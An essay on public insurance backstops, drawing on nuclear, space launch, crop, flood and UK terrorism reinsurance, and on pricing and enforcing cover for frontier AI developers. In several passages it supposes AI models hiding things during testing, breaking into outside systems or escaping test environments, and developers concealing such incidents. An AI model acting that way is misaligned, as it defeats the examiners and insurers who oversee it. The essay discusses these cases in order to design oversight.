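A company needs a licence to run a commercial reactor in the United States, and the Price-Anderson Act makes insurance a condition of that licence. The provision, reproduced in OpenJurist's *42 U.S.C. § 2210*, also lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission require an indemnity agreement. The safety rules are in the licence and the commission's regulations, not in the insurance contract. Commission inspectors work full time at the plants, and the insurers' engineers also visit. The commission can fine an operator or shut down its plant. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

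The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can penalise an operator through its licence without cancelling its cover. A reactor keeps its cover for as long as it operates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). People living near a badly run plant are therefore as well insured as people living near a well-run one.

Each nuclear site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident's damages exceed that, each of the 95 reactors in the industry pool would owe up to about $158 million, or $15 billion in total. A 5 percent surcharge may follow, after which the industry's liability ends and Congress decides whether to pay more. Five AI developers would each have to owe $3 billion to raise the same amount.

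The government has mostly left this scheme. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the commission, traces the change to November 1982, when the 80th large reactor received its licence and the industry's own layers of cover exceeded the original $560 million limit on liability. The government still indemnifies reactors below 100 megawatts. Such a plant needs at most $74 million of private insurance, and the government promises to cover the remaining $486 million or more. In return, the statute charges $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of heat the reactor can produce, so a reactor rated at 250 megawatts of heat would pay $7,500. That fee is too low to influence how anyone runs a reactor, so only the licence can do that.

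No American nuclear accident has caused public damage above the first layer. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 meltdown at Three Mile Island, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. This record doesn't show that the insurance bargain made plants safer, because the commission's safety rules would have applied with or without it. But the commission did add a condition after Three Mile Island, according to the backgrounder, because it worried that operators could not afford to clean up their own sites. It now requires $1.06 billion of property insurance at each site to pay for cleanup.

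AI proposals that copy the layers of nuclear cover usually leave out the licence. Without a licence or something equivalent, the nuclear model is mainly a way to divide the costs.

### The Energy Department's contractors

The Price-Anderson Act also protects the companies and universities that run the Energy Department's laboratories and weapons plants. The department promises to pay their liability for a nuclear accident, up to $16.6 billion, and charges them no premium. In 1988 Congress required this indemnity in every contract that carries a nuclear risk and, in the same law, created fines for the contractors it covers. The Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) explains how the indemnity and the fines work together.

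The fines do not affect the cover, which pays victims even if the contractor was grossly negligent. A nonprofit contractor's fines cannot exceed the fees it earns under the contract in that year. Employees and directors who knowingly break nuclear safety rules can face criminal penalties. The enforcement office is separate from the offices that run the projects, so the officials who impose a fine do not risk missing their own deadlines because of it.

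The department told Congress that the indemnity makes contractors more careful. It cited a good safety record, and contractors had commented that the best firms would refuse the work without cover. That is a fair argument for having an indemnity, but the fines and inspections explain the contractors' care at least as well, and the contractors had an obvious interest in keeping the cover.

The government can change the safety rules behind such a bargain while its promise to pay stays the same. The department rewrote its safety orders during the autumn and winter of 2025 to speed up a programme of experimental commercial reactors. NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026) reports that the new orders loosened protections for groundwater and raised the radiation dose a worker can receive before an official investigation begins. They cut about 750 pages,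 roughly two-thirds of the original text. Ten companies received the new orders before the public knew about them, according to NPR's *Secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules are made public* (2026). The department says the changes maintain safety and security. If the experimental reactors qualify for its indemnity, taxpayers now cover accidents at reactors held to looser rules than those in force when Congress extended the indemnity in 2024.

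Even an independent regulator can weaken. Donald Trump fired Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025, and more than 400 people have left the agency since Trump took office, according to ProPublica's *DOGE goes nuclear*. It quotes Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer, telling a meeting to "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do." A backstop that required developers to follow a regulator's current rules would weaken whenever the regulator did. Congress could guard against this by writing the most important requirements into the law that creates the backstop.

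### Space launch

The Federal Aviation Administration licenses commercial rocket launches and decides how much insurance each one needs by estimating the maximum probable loss, which is the largest loss whose probability is still above a set cutoff. The cutoff is one in ten million for harm to the general public and one in a hundred thousand for some government losses, according to eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations.

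Suppose a launch could go wrong in three ways:

| Accident | Probability | Loss to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Debris hits a warehouse | 1 in 1 million | $50 million |
| Debris hits a small town | 1 in 5 million | $120 million |
| Debris hits a crowded stadium | 1 in 50 million | $900 million |

The stadium accident falls below the cutoff, so the launch company must insure up to $120 million. The government may pay the next $1.5 billion of loss in 1989 dollars, which was about $2.7 billion when the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, published *Commercial Space Launches* (2012). The government's expected cost for this launch is ($900 million − $120 million) ÷ 50 million, or about $16. Congress must still appropriate the money after an accident, whereas the Energy Department can commit in advance to paying its contractors the full amount.

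If the estimate is too low, losses shift to the taxpayer. If the correct figure in the example were $300 million, the government would be exposed to $180 million of loss that the company should have insured. GAO recommended that the FAA review its method, and the FAA (2021) acknowledged in a report to Congress that the method's accuracy directly affects the chance that the government will have to pay. A committee convened by the FAA has also recommended changes to the calculation.

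The government can also pay from the first dollar for risks that insurers exclude because nobody sells cover for them at a reasonable price, provided that the launch company certifies that the exclusion is usual (eCFR). AI insurers are now writing many exclusions, so a backstop would need a similar rule. It would have to include a test of whether cover is available, because otherwise insurers and developers could agree to exclude anything expensive and leave the government to pay for it. Launch companies, their customers and their contractors must also promise not to sue one another or the government, which keeps the insurance money for third parties (FAA, *Financial Responsibility*).

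As in nuclear power, the safety conditions come with the licence. The FAA reviews the flight plan, and after a serious accident it can ground a rocket until the company has investigated. It can also impose fines, but these are small by the industry's standards. In September 2024 it proposed to fine SpaceX about $633,000 for violating its licence on two launches. A grounding probably worries a launch company more, and the FAA doesn't have to prove misconduct to order one.

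Licensed launches have so rarely harmed the public that the accident record can't show how much the insurance rule contributes to safety. The calculation behind the rule would also be hard to transfer to AI. Engineers can work out where the pieces of a rocket would fall and how many people live there, but nobody can say which AI accidents have a probability above one in ten million. A state could still base the retention on a specific accident, such as a model disabling a large cloud provider for three days, and require each developer to insure the estimated damage.

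### Crop insurance

American farmers insure their harvests through private companies, and the government pays roughly 60 percent of the premium on average. These subsidies came to about $6.7 billion in 2012, according to the Agriculture Department's Economic Research Service. To receive them, farmers must not drain wetlands to grow crops, and those with highly erodible land must follow an approved soil conservation plan.

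Congress created these conditions, known as conservation compliance, in 1985. In 1996 it stopped applying them to crop insurance, hoping that more farmers would buy cover, according to the National Sustainable Agriculture Coalition, which campaigned to restore the link. Participation rose sharply about four years later, but Congress also raised premium subsidies in 2000, so dropping the conditions may have had little to do with the increase. The 2014 Farm Bill restored the link after 18 years. A government trying to attract AI developers into a voluntary backstop would face the same temptation to drop its conditions.

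A farmer who breaks the rules can still buy crop insurance but loses the whole premium subsidy, according to farmdoc daily, an agricultural policy site at the University of Illinois. For other farm programmes, the consequences range from a temporary exemption while the farmer fixes the problem to repayment of past years' benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service (2014). Farmers certify their compliance on a form, the Agriculture Department's conservation staff inspect a sample of farms, and a different agency in the department decides on the benefits.

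The soil rule has the best evidence of any condition in these four programmes. Between 1982 and 1997, erosion on water-erodible land fell by 39 percent in fields covered by the rule, which the USDA Economic Research Service found was significantly more than in fields outside it. Erosion also fell sharply in those other fields, so the rule explains only part of the improvement. In those years the penalty was mostly the loss of farm payments other than insurance, so the comparison is evidence for conditions on public money in general. Claassen and Bowman (2017), in *Conservation Compliance in the Crop Insurance Era*, concluded that without the insurance link many farms would now have much less reason to comply.

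Enforcement has fallen short of the rules. GAO reported in 2003 that almost half of the department's conservation field offices were not carrying out the provisions as required. Some offices lacked staff, and staff in others were uncomfortable policing the farmers they normally helped. GAO also found that officials had waived penalties without adequate justification. Committees of farmers elected by their neighbours had a say in these waivers.

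A farmer deciding whether to comply can compare the cost of the conservation plan, *c*, with the expected penalty. If *q* is the chance that an inspector detects a violation, *s* the chance that officials then apply the penalty, and *V* the value of the subsidy, a farmer who thinks only about money complies when

*q* × *s* × *V* > *c*.

Suppose the subsidy is worth $18,000 a year. If inspectors catch 5 percent of violations and officials waive half the penalties, the expected penalty is $450 a year. A farmer whose plan costs more than that would lose money by following it just to keep the subsidy. Many farmers complied anyway, perhaps because losing several years of payments at once would be ruinous, or because they wanted to keep their soil.

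### Flood insurance

The federal government has sold flood insurance since 1968, because private insurers mostly would not. Residents can buy it only if their town or county adopts and enforces building rules. The main rule requires a new house in a mapped flood zone to have its lowest floor at or above the height that floodwater has a 1 percent chance of reaching in any year. The same rule applies to an older house if repairing it would cost at least half its value.

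Local officials issue building permits, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and the states check on the officials. FEMA can put a community on probation, which adds a $50 yearly surcharge to each policy. If that fails, it can suspend the community, and then nobody there can buy or renew a federal flood policy.

The Community Rating System, which began in 1990, rewards communities that do more than the minimum. They earn points for steps such as keeping land open near rivers, improving drainage and warning residents about floods. The points put each community in one of ten classes, and each class above the lowest takes another 5 percent off premiums in the flood zone, up to 45 percent. Unlike a pass-or-fail standard, this gives towns that already meet the minimum a reason to keep improving. But the discount goes to everyone in the flood zone, including homeowners who have done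 nothing.

FEMA says that buildings built to its standards suffer about 80 percent less flood damage each year than other buildings. That is good evidence that raising houses reduces damage, but weaker evidence that making insurance conditional on building rules does, because some places would have adopted the rules anyway. Critics argue that subsidised cover has encouraged people to build in flood zones.

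After Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022, many owners in Lee County repaired badly damaged homes without permits. FEMA announced in spring 2024 that the county and several of its towns would lose a 25 percent discount on flood insurance. Local officials objected, and FEMA relented by that summer. But in November it put one town, Fort Myers Beach, on probation, which ended the discount there. The case was difficult partly because the penalty would have applied to every policyholder in the area, including those who had followed the rules.

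### What makes a condition bind

In the formula, a condition fails if either *q* or *s* is close to zero, however valuable the cover is. Conduct that an inspector can see raises *q*. A checker with no stake in the activity raises *s*, and so does a penalty that officials can use without hurting bystanders. The programmes differ a good deal on these points:

| Programme | Is the checker separate? | Can an inspector see the conduct? | Will officials use the penalty? |
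|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | Yes, though under political pressure since 2025 | Mostly, with inspectors on site | Yes, including shutdowns |
| Energy Department contractors | Partly; a separate office in the same department | Mostly | Yes, because cover stays in force |
| Space launch | Partly; the FAA also promotes the industry | Yes, before and during flight | Yes for groundings; fines are small |
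| Crop insurance | Weakly; advisers also inspect | Yes, on farms they visit | Often not |
| Flood insurance | Yes for FEMA, but local officials issue permits | Yes; anyone can measure a floor's height | Reluctantly |
| Frontier developers, autumn 2026 | No federal regulator checks compliance | Only in part | No penalty tied to cover exists |

Crop insurance can influence farmers' conduct because the government pays more than half the premium, which raises the value of the cover, *V*. An AI developer has little reason to want cover at its full price, so a backstop needs either a subsidy that the state can withdraw or a licence that the developer cannot do without. A subsidy pays companies to be careful, but if it is too generous it will also encourage them to build more of what the public is insuring.

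### Frontier developers

Inspectors can check some of what a frontier developer does, such as isolating its agents or starting a large training run, nearly as easily as the height of a floor. It is much harder to tell whether the developer's staff took a warning seriously, or whether a model concealed something during testing. A backstop could attach automatic penalties to what inspectors can measure and leave the rest to examiners' judgement. But developers might then spend their effort on the measurable items, just as a farmer can keep a conservation plan on file without following it.

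AI does not yet have a separate body to check safety compliance. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but developers will choose the auditors, and the federal bill that would license verifiers has not passed. An agency responsible for promoting American AI would be a poor choice for the job, for the same reason that farm advisers were reluctant inspectors. At a minimum, the government should require an arrangement like the Energy Department's, which has a separate enforcement office inside the department that wants the work done. A body outside the department would be better, because the same leaders can rewrite the rules and oversee the office that enforces them.

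The penalty is probably the hardest part. Suppose public cover is worth $1 billion a year to a developer after premiums, and genuine compliance costs $0.6 billion. The developer would gain from complying only if the chance of being caught and losing cover exceeded 60 percent. Even if inspectors caught 80 percent of violations, officials would have to withdraw cover in more than three out of four of those cases. That seems unlikely with only about five frontier developers. Cancelling one developer's cover could frighten its lenders, disrupt thousands of customers and leave future victims unpaid. FEMA hesitated even to withdraw a discount from a Florida county, where far less was at stake.

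Smaller penalties that officials are willing to use are likely to be a better deterrent. The state could raise a developer's premium or retention, fine it as the Energy Department fines its contractors, or withhold cover for its next model until it has fixed the problem. The amounts would have to be far larger than the $1 million maximum fine in California's transparency law. If inspectors caught 80 percent of violations and officials always imposed the fine, it would need to exceed $750 million to deter a developer that saves $600 million by ignoring a rule.

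As the FAA does with groundings, the state could automatically suspend cover for a developer's new models when one of its models breaks into an outside system. The suspension would last until the developer had explained the failure and an examiner had accepted the explanation, and officials would not need to accuse anyone. The developer would lose time, which matters a great deal to companies racing one another. Because the delay might also give it a reason to hide the incident, the penalty for concealment should be much larger than the loss from the delay.

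## Pool Re's discounts for security measures

A state that insures firms can also reward precautions with lower prices. Pool Re, Britain's public reinsurance scheme for terrorism, gave large businesses a discount for about ten years if they protected their premises against attack. The discount rose from 2.5 to 10 percent, but it seems to have ended in 2025, when Pool Re changed how it charges for cover.

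### How Pool Re works

In 1992 the IRA bombed the Baltic Exchange in London, and British insurers responded by excluding terrorism from commercial property policies. Businesses in the big cities struggled to insure their buildings, so the industry and the government created Pool Re the next year. Pool Re is a mutual with more than 100 member insurers. A member sells terrorism cover to businesses, pays claims up to its retention and recovers the rest from Pool Re, with no upper limit.

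The Treasury backs Pool Re with an unlimited loan facility, but several layers of private money would pay first. Pool Re (2026) gives their size on 31 March 2026:

| Who pays, in order | Amount |
|---|---|
| Member insurers, through their retentions | £0.45 billion |
| Pool Re's fund, first part | £0.45 billion |
| Investors in a catastrophe bond | £0.10 billion |
| Private reinsurers | £2.75 billion |
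| The rest of Pool Re's fund | £6.99 billion |
| Premiums that Pool Re has already paid to the Treasury | £2.37 billion |
| The Treasury's loan facility | Unlimited |

Pool Re pays the Treasury for this guarantee every year. These payments totalled £2.14 billion as of Pool Re's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–2025* (2025), so the latest was about £230 million. Any money Pool Re draws under the guarantee is a loan, which it would presumably repay from later premiums.

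Pool Re has paid out £634 million for 13 attacks since 1993 and has never called on the guarantee. Taxpayers have done well from the arrangement so far, but no attack has caused losses large enough to come near the upper layers of cover.

Two rules limit adverse selection. An insurer that sells terrorism cover must reinsure all its eligible policies with Pool Re, as must its parent and subsidiaries, according to the scheme guide (Pool Re, 2024). A business that wants terrorism cover must generally buy it for all its property, so it cannot insure only the building it thinks is most at risk.

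The scheme also addresses the trigger problem in the AI proposals. The Treasury must certify that an event was an act of terrorism before Pool Re can claim on the guarantee, but a tribunal can overrule a refusal.

### From 2.5 to 10 percent

Until 2025, Pool Re charged its members by a tariff. According to its *Members Note*, the rate for property damage depended on which of four postcode zones the building was in, while a single national rate applied to lost business. Central London was one zone, and other major cities and urban areas were another. Two offices of the same value in the same zone therefore cost the same to reinsure, even if only one had guards and barriers.

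In June 2015 Pool Re began to make an exception. Under a government programme called Crowded Places, run with counter-terrorism police, businesses could apply for a "loss mitigation credit" of 2.5 percent, according to Insurance Post's *Pool Re to encourage non-members to offer mitigation credit*. In 2018 Pool Re added an online questionnaire, the Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool, and offered 5 percent to businesses that did well enough on it. It later raised the discount twice. The savings below assume a premium of £17,000 a year throughout:

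| Year | How a business earned the discount | Discount | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Working with counter-terrorism police | 2.5% | £425 |
| 2018 | Passing the self-assessment | 5% | £850 |
| 2020 | Passing the self-assessment | 7.5% | £1,275 |
| 2022 | Passing the self-assessment | 10% | £1,700 |

Businesses could use the tool only if they had property with a total insured value of at least £50 million, most of it not housing, according to youTalk-insurance's *Pool Re video introducing their Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool*. Smaller firms, which are less likely to employ security staff, could not earn the discount this way.

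### Who checked the answers

The tool covers five subjects: physical security, personnel security, computer systems, housekeeping, and risk management and emergency procedures. Each has 10 to 35 multiple-choice questions. The business appoints its own assessor. Software compares the answers with government advice, rates each subject red, amber or green, and recommends improvements.

A business that meets the standard receives a certificate and sends it to its broker or insurer. In the later version of the scheme, it keeps the discount for three years. A business that falls short faces no penalty and can retake individual sets of questions, according to Pool Re's leaflet on the tool.

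The leaflet does not mention a site visit or any other outside check. It also says the answers will be kept confidential, so the insurer presumably sees only the certificate. The scheme relied on businesses to answer honestly, though one that lied might have trouble with a later claim.

Confidentiality makes sense if the aim is to help a business find its own weaknesses, because managers are more likely to admit to a broken camera if nobody will punish them for it. But once the answers also decide a payment, the business has a reason to overstate its security. It sees its results immediately and can improve its rating by changing an answer instead of fixing the camera.

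### What the discount was worth

In January 2020 Pool Re cut its rate for business interruption cover, which insures income lost while a business cannot operate, from 0.019 to 0.017 percent of the insured amount (Insurance Journal, 2020). At the new rate, £100 million of cover cost £17,000 a year, so the 7.5 percent discount saved £1,275, enough to pay a security guard for 85 hours at £15 an hour. The business would also have saved on its property cover, but at similar rates the total saving would still have been small compared with the cost of permanent guards or barriers.

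Businesses gained more from the general price cut than from the discount. Lowering the rate from 0.019 to 0.017 percent took £2,000 off the price of the same cover without the business having to do anything. In October 2022 Pool Re cut its prices again, by an average of 14 percent. If the business interruption rate fell by that much, the £17,000 premium became £14,620, and the new 10 percent discount was worth £1,462 a year, £187 more than the 7.5 percent discount had been worth in 2020. As cover gets cheaper, a percentage discount is worth less, even though the cost of security stays the same.

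Even these savings might not have reached the customer in full, because the credit reduced what the insurer paid Pool Re and each insurer set its own prices. If an insurer charged a customer £25,000 and passed £17,000 of that to Pool Re, the £1,275 credit would have cut the customer's bill by at most 5.1 percent.

There is a reasonable case for keeping such a discount small, because the owner of a building controls only part of its risk. A van bomb aimed at a bank can wreck neighbouring offices however good their locks are, so an insurer that gave a large discount for good locks would collect too little in premiums. Better security at one site may also lead an attacker to choose another, and a pool that insures both sites gains less from this than the owner of the first site does.

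Pool Re does not appear to have published figures on how many businesses earned the discount, and there seems to be no study of whether the discount changed what they spent on security. The main evidence is two testimonials on Pool Re's web page *Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool*. The clothing retailer Next wrote that the self-assessment showed its staff where they needed to improve. JLL, a property manager, reported that a client had learned how mature its security was and obtained a discount. Neither company mentioned any spending to earn the discount, and Pool Re chose which testimonials to publish.

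A figure for uptake would not show whether the discount led businesses to improve their security. Businesses that were already well protected had the most reason to take the test, since they could collect the discount without changing anything.

### The yearly contract of 2025

On 1 April 2025 Pool Re replaced the tariff, which priced each building separately, with a yearly contract for each insurer. Pool Re now sets one premium for everything the insurer covers, using a model of terrorist attacks that distinguishes 350,000 postcodes. The contract wording is the same for every member, but a schedule sets out each member's premium and retentions.

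The *Members Note* criticises the old tariff for taking no account of how an insurer's risks accumulate. Suppose two insurers each cover ten £10 million buildings in the same zone. One insurer's buildings are all in a single street, while the other's are in ten different streets. Each street has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a bomb that destroys everything in it, and each insurer has a £20 million retention.

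| | All in one street | One in each of ten streets |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer's loss from one bomb | £100 million | £10 million |
| Insurer's expected loss a year | £100,000 | £100,000 |
| Pool Re's payment after one bomb | £80 million | Nothing |
| Pool Re's expected loss a year | £80,000 | Almost nothing |

Both insurers would have paid the same under the tariff. Using a model of the whole portfolio, Pool Re can charge the first insurer much more, but it phases in the difference to protect members from sudden increases.

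Insurers also became able to choose their retention. An insurer can keep more of the risk in return for a lower premium, but its retention cannot go below a minimum. Pool Re calculates this minimum from the insurer's share of total premiums. If the retention for the whole scheme were £450 million, an insurer that paid 4 percent of all premiums would have a minimum of £18 million. Pool Re's chief underwriting officer can also set a figure for each insurer, and the higher of the two applies.

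Each insurer now has separate retentions for conventional attacks, such as bombs, and for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber attacks. It never bears more in a year than the larger of the two. This lets an insurer keep more of the risk it understands and pass on most of the risk it doesn't.

Insurers have chosen to keep more of the risk. Members' combined retentions rose from £275 million before the change to £452 million in April 2025 and £536 million a year later. The minimums could explain part of the rise, but Pool Re (2025) reported that many insurers took on higher retentions at the first renewal. This moves risk away from the taxpayer, as the Treasury had asked.

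### Where the security incentive went

The fixed discount for good security seems to have disappeared along with the tariff. The guide to the new scheme lists only discounts of 3 to 10 percent for customers who insure a site for less than its full value, whatever its security. An insurer can still reward a customer for good security at its own expense.

The discount an insurer would offer for better security depends on its retention. If a customer has an expected loss of £10,000 a year, the insurer might bear £2,000 of it through its retention and Pool Re the other £8,000. If better security halves both amounts, the insurer saves £1,000 and Pool Re saves £4,000. Unless Pool Re then lowers the insurer's premium, the insurer has no reason to offer the customer a discount of more than £1,000. Higher retentions improve this incentive because more of the saving goes to the company that deals with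 the customer.

In June 2026 Pool Re introduced a self-assessment called TERRA, which gives a business a grade and a file of evidence to show its insurer. The announcement, covered in *Pool Re launches TERRA to help policyholders manage terrorism risk* (Wells, 2026), did not promise a fixed discount. The evidence is an improvement on a certificate alone because the insurer can question it, but the business still assesses itself.

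Pool Re still offers a discount, but for a different purpose. Since April 2026 it has charged insurers less if they include terrorism cover as standard in policies for small and medium-sized businesses. *Pool Re launches new SME incentive scheme to increase terrorism cover uptake* (Wells, 2026) cites a survey in which only 4 percent of these businesses had dedicated cover. The aim is sensible, but the discount now rewards selling more insurance, whereas the old one was at least meant to reward preventing losses. Public insurers often face pressure to make cover widely available, which is one reason their prices tend to become uniform.

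Efforts to improve security have shifted to legislation and direct spending. The Terrorism (Protection of Premises) Act 2025, known as Martyn's Law, will require many public venues and events to prepare for an attack once it comes into force. Pool Re pays for projects it chooses with the Home Office, including one that removes radioactive caesium from medical equipment so that nobody can steal it for a weapon. It has also put about £65 million into security start-ups. A pool can fund work that benefits all its members but that no single customer would pay for.

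### What carries over to AI developers

The questionnaire would be a poor model for a pool with about five members. Pool Re had good reason to let businesses assess themselves, because an inspection could easily have cost more than a £1,275 discount. When the state covers tens of billions of dollars for each developer, it can afford to inspect each one in person. A three-year certificate would also be useless, since even a yearly one would go out of date within months.

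A 10 percent discount would not make sense for AI developers, because a developer controls far more of its own risk than a shop owner does. The expected losses of careful and careless developers could differ by far more than 10 percent, and the discount would have to be correspondingly larger.

The yearly contract would transfer to AI more easily, since five developers could each have their own premium and retention under common terms. But Pool Re's model uses about two million rows of data that its members supply each year, and nothing comparable exists for AI catastrophes. The minimum retention may therefore be more useful than the premium, because an official can raise it when an examination finds a weakness, without estimating a probability. A higher retention would put a larger share of a developer's assets at stake, but it would deter the developer only up to the value of those assets.

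Letting developers choose a higher retention could also reveal how likely they think a large loss is. Suppose a developer could cover the first $5 billion of any loss and pay a premium of $500 million a year, or cover the first $20 billion and pay $300 million. The second option saves $200 million a year but costs up to $15 billion more after a disaster, so it is worth taking if the developer believes the yearly chance of a loss that large is below about 1.3 percent. Refusing it would suggest to the state that the developer took the danger seriously or knew something worrying. A developer that accepted might be safe or overconfident, but it would bear more of the loss from a disaster.

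If the state insured insurers and not developers, the street example would apply almost exactly. An insurer whose customers all depend on one model is like the insurer with ten buildings in one street. The state should charge it more than an insurer whose customers use several models, which a flat rate per policy would not do.

Smoothing premiums would cause more trouble in a small pool than in a large one. If Pool Re undercharges one of its hundred members, the others barely notice. If a pool of five undercharged its riskiest developer by $400 million, the other four would each have to pay $100 million more. They would rightly object, because smoothing would delay the premium increase that the riskiest developer most needed as a warning.

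Pool Re's rule on insuring everything should carry over to AI reinsurance with little change. Without it, a developer could buy cover for its well-tested public models and move its most dangerous experiments to a subsidiary that never applied for cover. The state could still withhold cover from a new model until it passed a test, because the state, not the developer, would then be choosing what to leave out.

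Pool Re has also had 33 years to build its £7.4 billion fund. Five developers each paying $400 million a year would need ten years to collect $20 billion, excluding investment returns. Until then, taxpayers would start paying for a large accident at a much lower level of losses than in Britain, unless the developers also promised to pay after an accident, as American nuclear operators do.

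## Calculating a premium from a developer's risk

Pool Re's discount for good security never exceeded 10 percent and did not depend on how much the security reduced the risk. The state could instead base each AI developer's premium on an estimate of what that developer is likely to cost it, so a developer whose precautions lowered the estimate would pay less. The calculation is simple, but the probabilities it uses are very uncertain.

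### The price of a layer

Insurers describe a large risk with an exceedance curve, which gives the yearly chance that a loss will exceed any given size. They already do this for cyberattacks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites a 2023 estimate by the insurer Coalition that insured cyber losses in the United States have a 1 in 250 chance of exceeding $30 billion in a year.

The curve gives the price of a layer because the insurer pays each dollar in it only when the loss is large enough to reach that dollar. The dollar that sits $15 billion up the stack costs, on average, one dollar times the chance of a loss above $15 billion. Adding up every dollar between the bottom of the layer, *a*, and the top, *b*, gives

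expected yearly cost = ∫ₐᵇ P(*L* > *x*) d*x*,

where P(*L* > *x*) is the chance that the loss *L* exceeds the size *x*.

Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a loss above $10 billion, and that the chance falls in inverse proportion to size, so that it is 0.5 percent for $20 billion and 0.2 percent for $50 billion. The layer from $10 billion to $50 billion then costs

1% × $10 billion × ln(50 ÷ 10) ≈ $161 million a year,

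where ln is the natural logarithm. The lower part of the layer accounts for most of the cost:

| Part of the layer | Chance of reaching the bottom | Chance of passing the top | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion to $20 billion | 1% | 0.5% | $69 million |
| $20 billion to $30 billion | 0.5% | 0.33% | $41 million |
| $30 billion to $40 billion | 0.33% | 0.25% | $29 million |
| $40 billion to $50 billion | 0.25% | 0.2% | $22 million |

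If the developer halves the chance of a loss at every size, the layer costs half as much, about $80 million, so the premium should fall by the same amount. A 10 percent discount would save the developer only $16 million. A developer that could halve its risk by spending $50 million a year would do so for an $80 million discount but not for a $16 million one.

Even the full $80 million understates the benefit, because halving the chance of a loss also reduces expected losses above the layer. On the same curve, losses between $50 billion and $1 trillion have an expected cost of $300 million a year, which would fall by $150 million. If the cover stops at $50 billion, the developer receives no financial reward for that reduction.

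The shape of the curve is a guess. If the chance of a loss fell with the square of its size, the same 1 percent would give a price of $80 million for the layer, and if it fell with the square root, the price would be $247 million. Under inverse proportion, each doubling of the layer's upper limit adds $69 million, however high the limit already is, so a promise to pay unlimited losses has no finite price unless someone assumes a largest possible loss. This is a good reason to cap the government's liability, as FDD asked for in cyber reinsurance.

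### Uncertainty and capital

The 1 percent chance of a loss above $10 billion is an uncertain estimate. If the chance could be anywhere from 0.1 to 5 percent, the price of the layer ranges from $16 million to $805 million a year. An insurer that gave equal weight to 0.1, 1 and 5 percent would have to charge $327 million, based on the average of about 2 percent. That is twice the price at 1 percent, because the 5 percent possibility contributes most of the expected loss, and it doesn't include anything the insurer adds for its dislike of uncertainty.

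A developer can therefore lower its premium by ruling out the worst possibility. If examiners with full access ruled out 5 percent but still could not choose between the other two, the price would fall to about $89 million. Opening its systems would save the developer $239 million a year without any change in how it behaved. Trout and colleagues recommend rewarding access in this way, though their recommendation is for businesses that use AI agents. A developer that refused access would keep paying the higher price, which seems right, since the firms with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse.

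Insurers add loadings to the expected loss to cover uncertainty, expenses and the capital they must hold. A private reinsurer covering this layer would need to be able to pay $40 billion. If its investors wanted 4 percentage points a year more than safe bonds pay, the capital alone would cost $1.6 billion a year, ten times the expected loss. The state can borrow after a disaster, so it does not need to set that money aside, but taxpayers still bear the risk. Some methods drawn from financial markets and option formulas attempt to price that risk.

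How the state adds a loading affects the incentive. Trout and colleagues sketch a formula in which the terms multiply:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin).

Exposure measures how much the customer uses AI. The system and sector terms adjust for the safeguards in place and the kind of business, and accumulation adds a charge for one cause producing many claims at once. Because the terms are multiplied together, halving the probability halves the whole premium, including loadings. With a loading of 50 percent, the developer in the example would pay $241 million, and halving its risk would save it $121 million. Replacing the loading with a fixed charge of $80 million would bring in the same revenue, but halving the risk would then save only $80 million. The percentage loading is the better choice here because the larger saving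 makes up for some of the benefit above $50 billion that the premium would otherwise leave out.

### Engineering inspection

Nuclear insurance shows how inspections can help set a premium. American Nuclear Insurers is the only pool that sells nuclear liability cover in the United States, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The pool's *Engineering for Safety* explains that its engineers inspect insured sites partly to reduce risk and partly to gather "underwriting and rating information". They also review operating incidents, planned changes to plants and new reactor designs, according to the pool's list of services.

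The inspections produce an engineering rating factor, which can add a surcharge to a plant's base premium. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineering reports.

There is some evidence that the factor tracks real differences in safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* says it correlates with the regulator's reports and with a safety index kept by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspection body. The paper cites a 2022 dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety*, which studied nuclear power, pollution and healthcare cybersecurity and concluded that insurance can improve safety. But American Nuclear Insurers says it keeps in touch with the regulator and the Institute to avoid repeating their work, so all three may be relying partly on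 the same observations.

Trout's 2025 article also claims that the insurers estimated accident risk better than the government did. A 1981 study calculated that their premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), while the latest government-commissioned report had estimated one in 20,000. In 1992 the commission reviewed actual events and found the insurers' estimate more accurate. This is encouraging, but premiums also include loadings, which are charges added on top of expected losses. Unless the study removed them completely, the insurers' higher estimate may partly reflect caution about a risk they could not measure.

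A price difference of 40 percent may also be too small. The NRC told Congress in 2021 that American nuclear plants' estimates of the chance of core damage from fires, earthquakes and other external events varied by several orders of magnitude. Some of the variation in the earthquake estimates came from differences in method, so the plants' actual risks probably vary less. Still, if one plant were ten times as dangerous as another, a 40 percent surcharge would leave the safer plant paying for much of the other's extra risk.

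The regulator's Accident Sequence Precursor Program uses another technique, which might suit AI better. It calculates how much each incident that did no great harm raised the chance of core damage, which provides information about catastrophes from events that are common enough to count. An AI insurer could treat a model's escape from a test environment in the same way. If a developer had four escapes in a year, and examiners judged that each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in a loss above $10 billion, the escapes would add 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of such a loss and $64 million to the price of the layer.

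Nuclear engineers can model how a failed pump leads to a melted core, but nobody has an equivalent model for AI, so an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000 would be little more than an opinion. If premiums rose with reported incidents, the developer that searched hardest for AI escapes would also report the most and pay more than a rival that did not look. An insurer would have to charge for poor detection as well as for incidents, or developers would have a reason to stop looking.

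### Test scores

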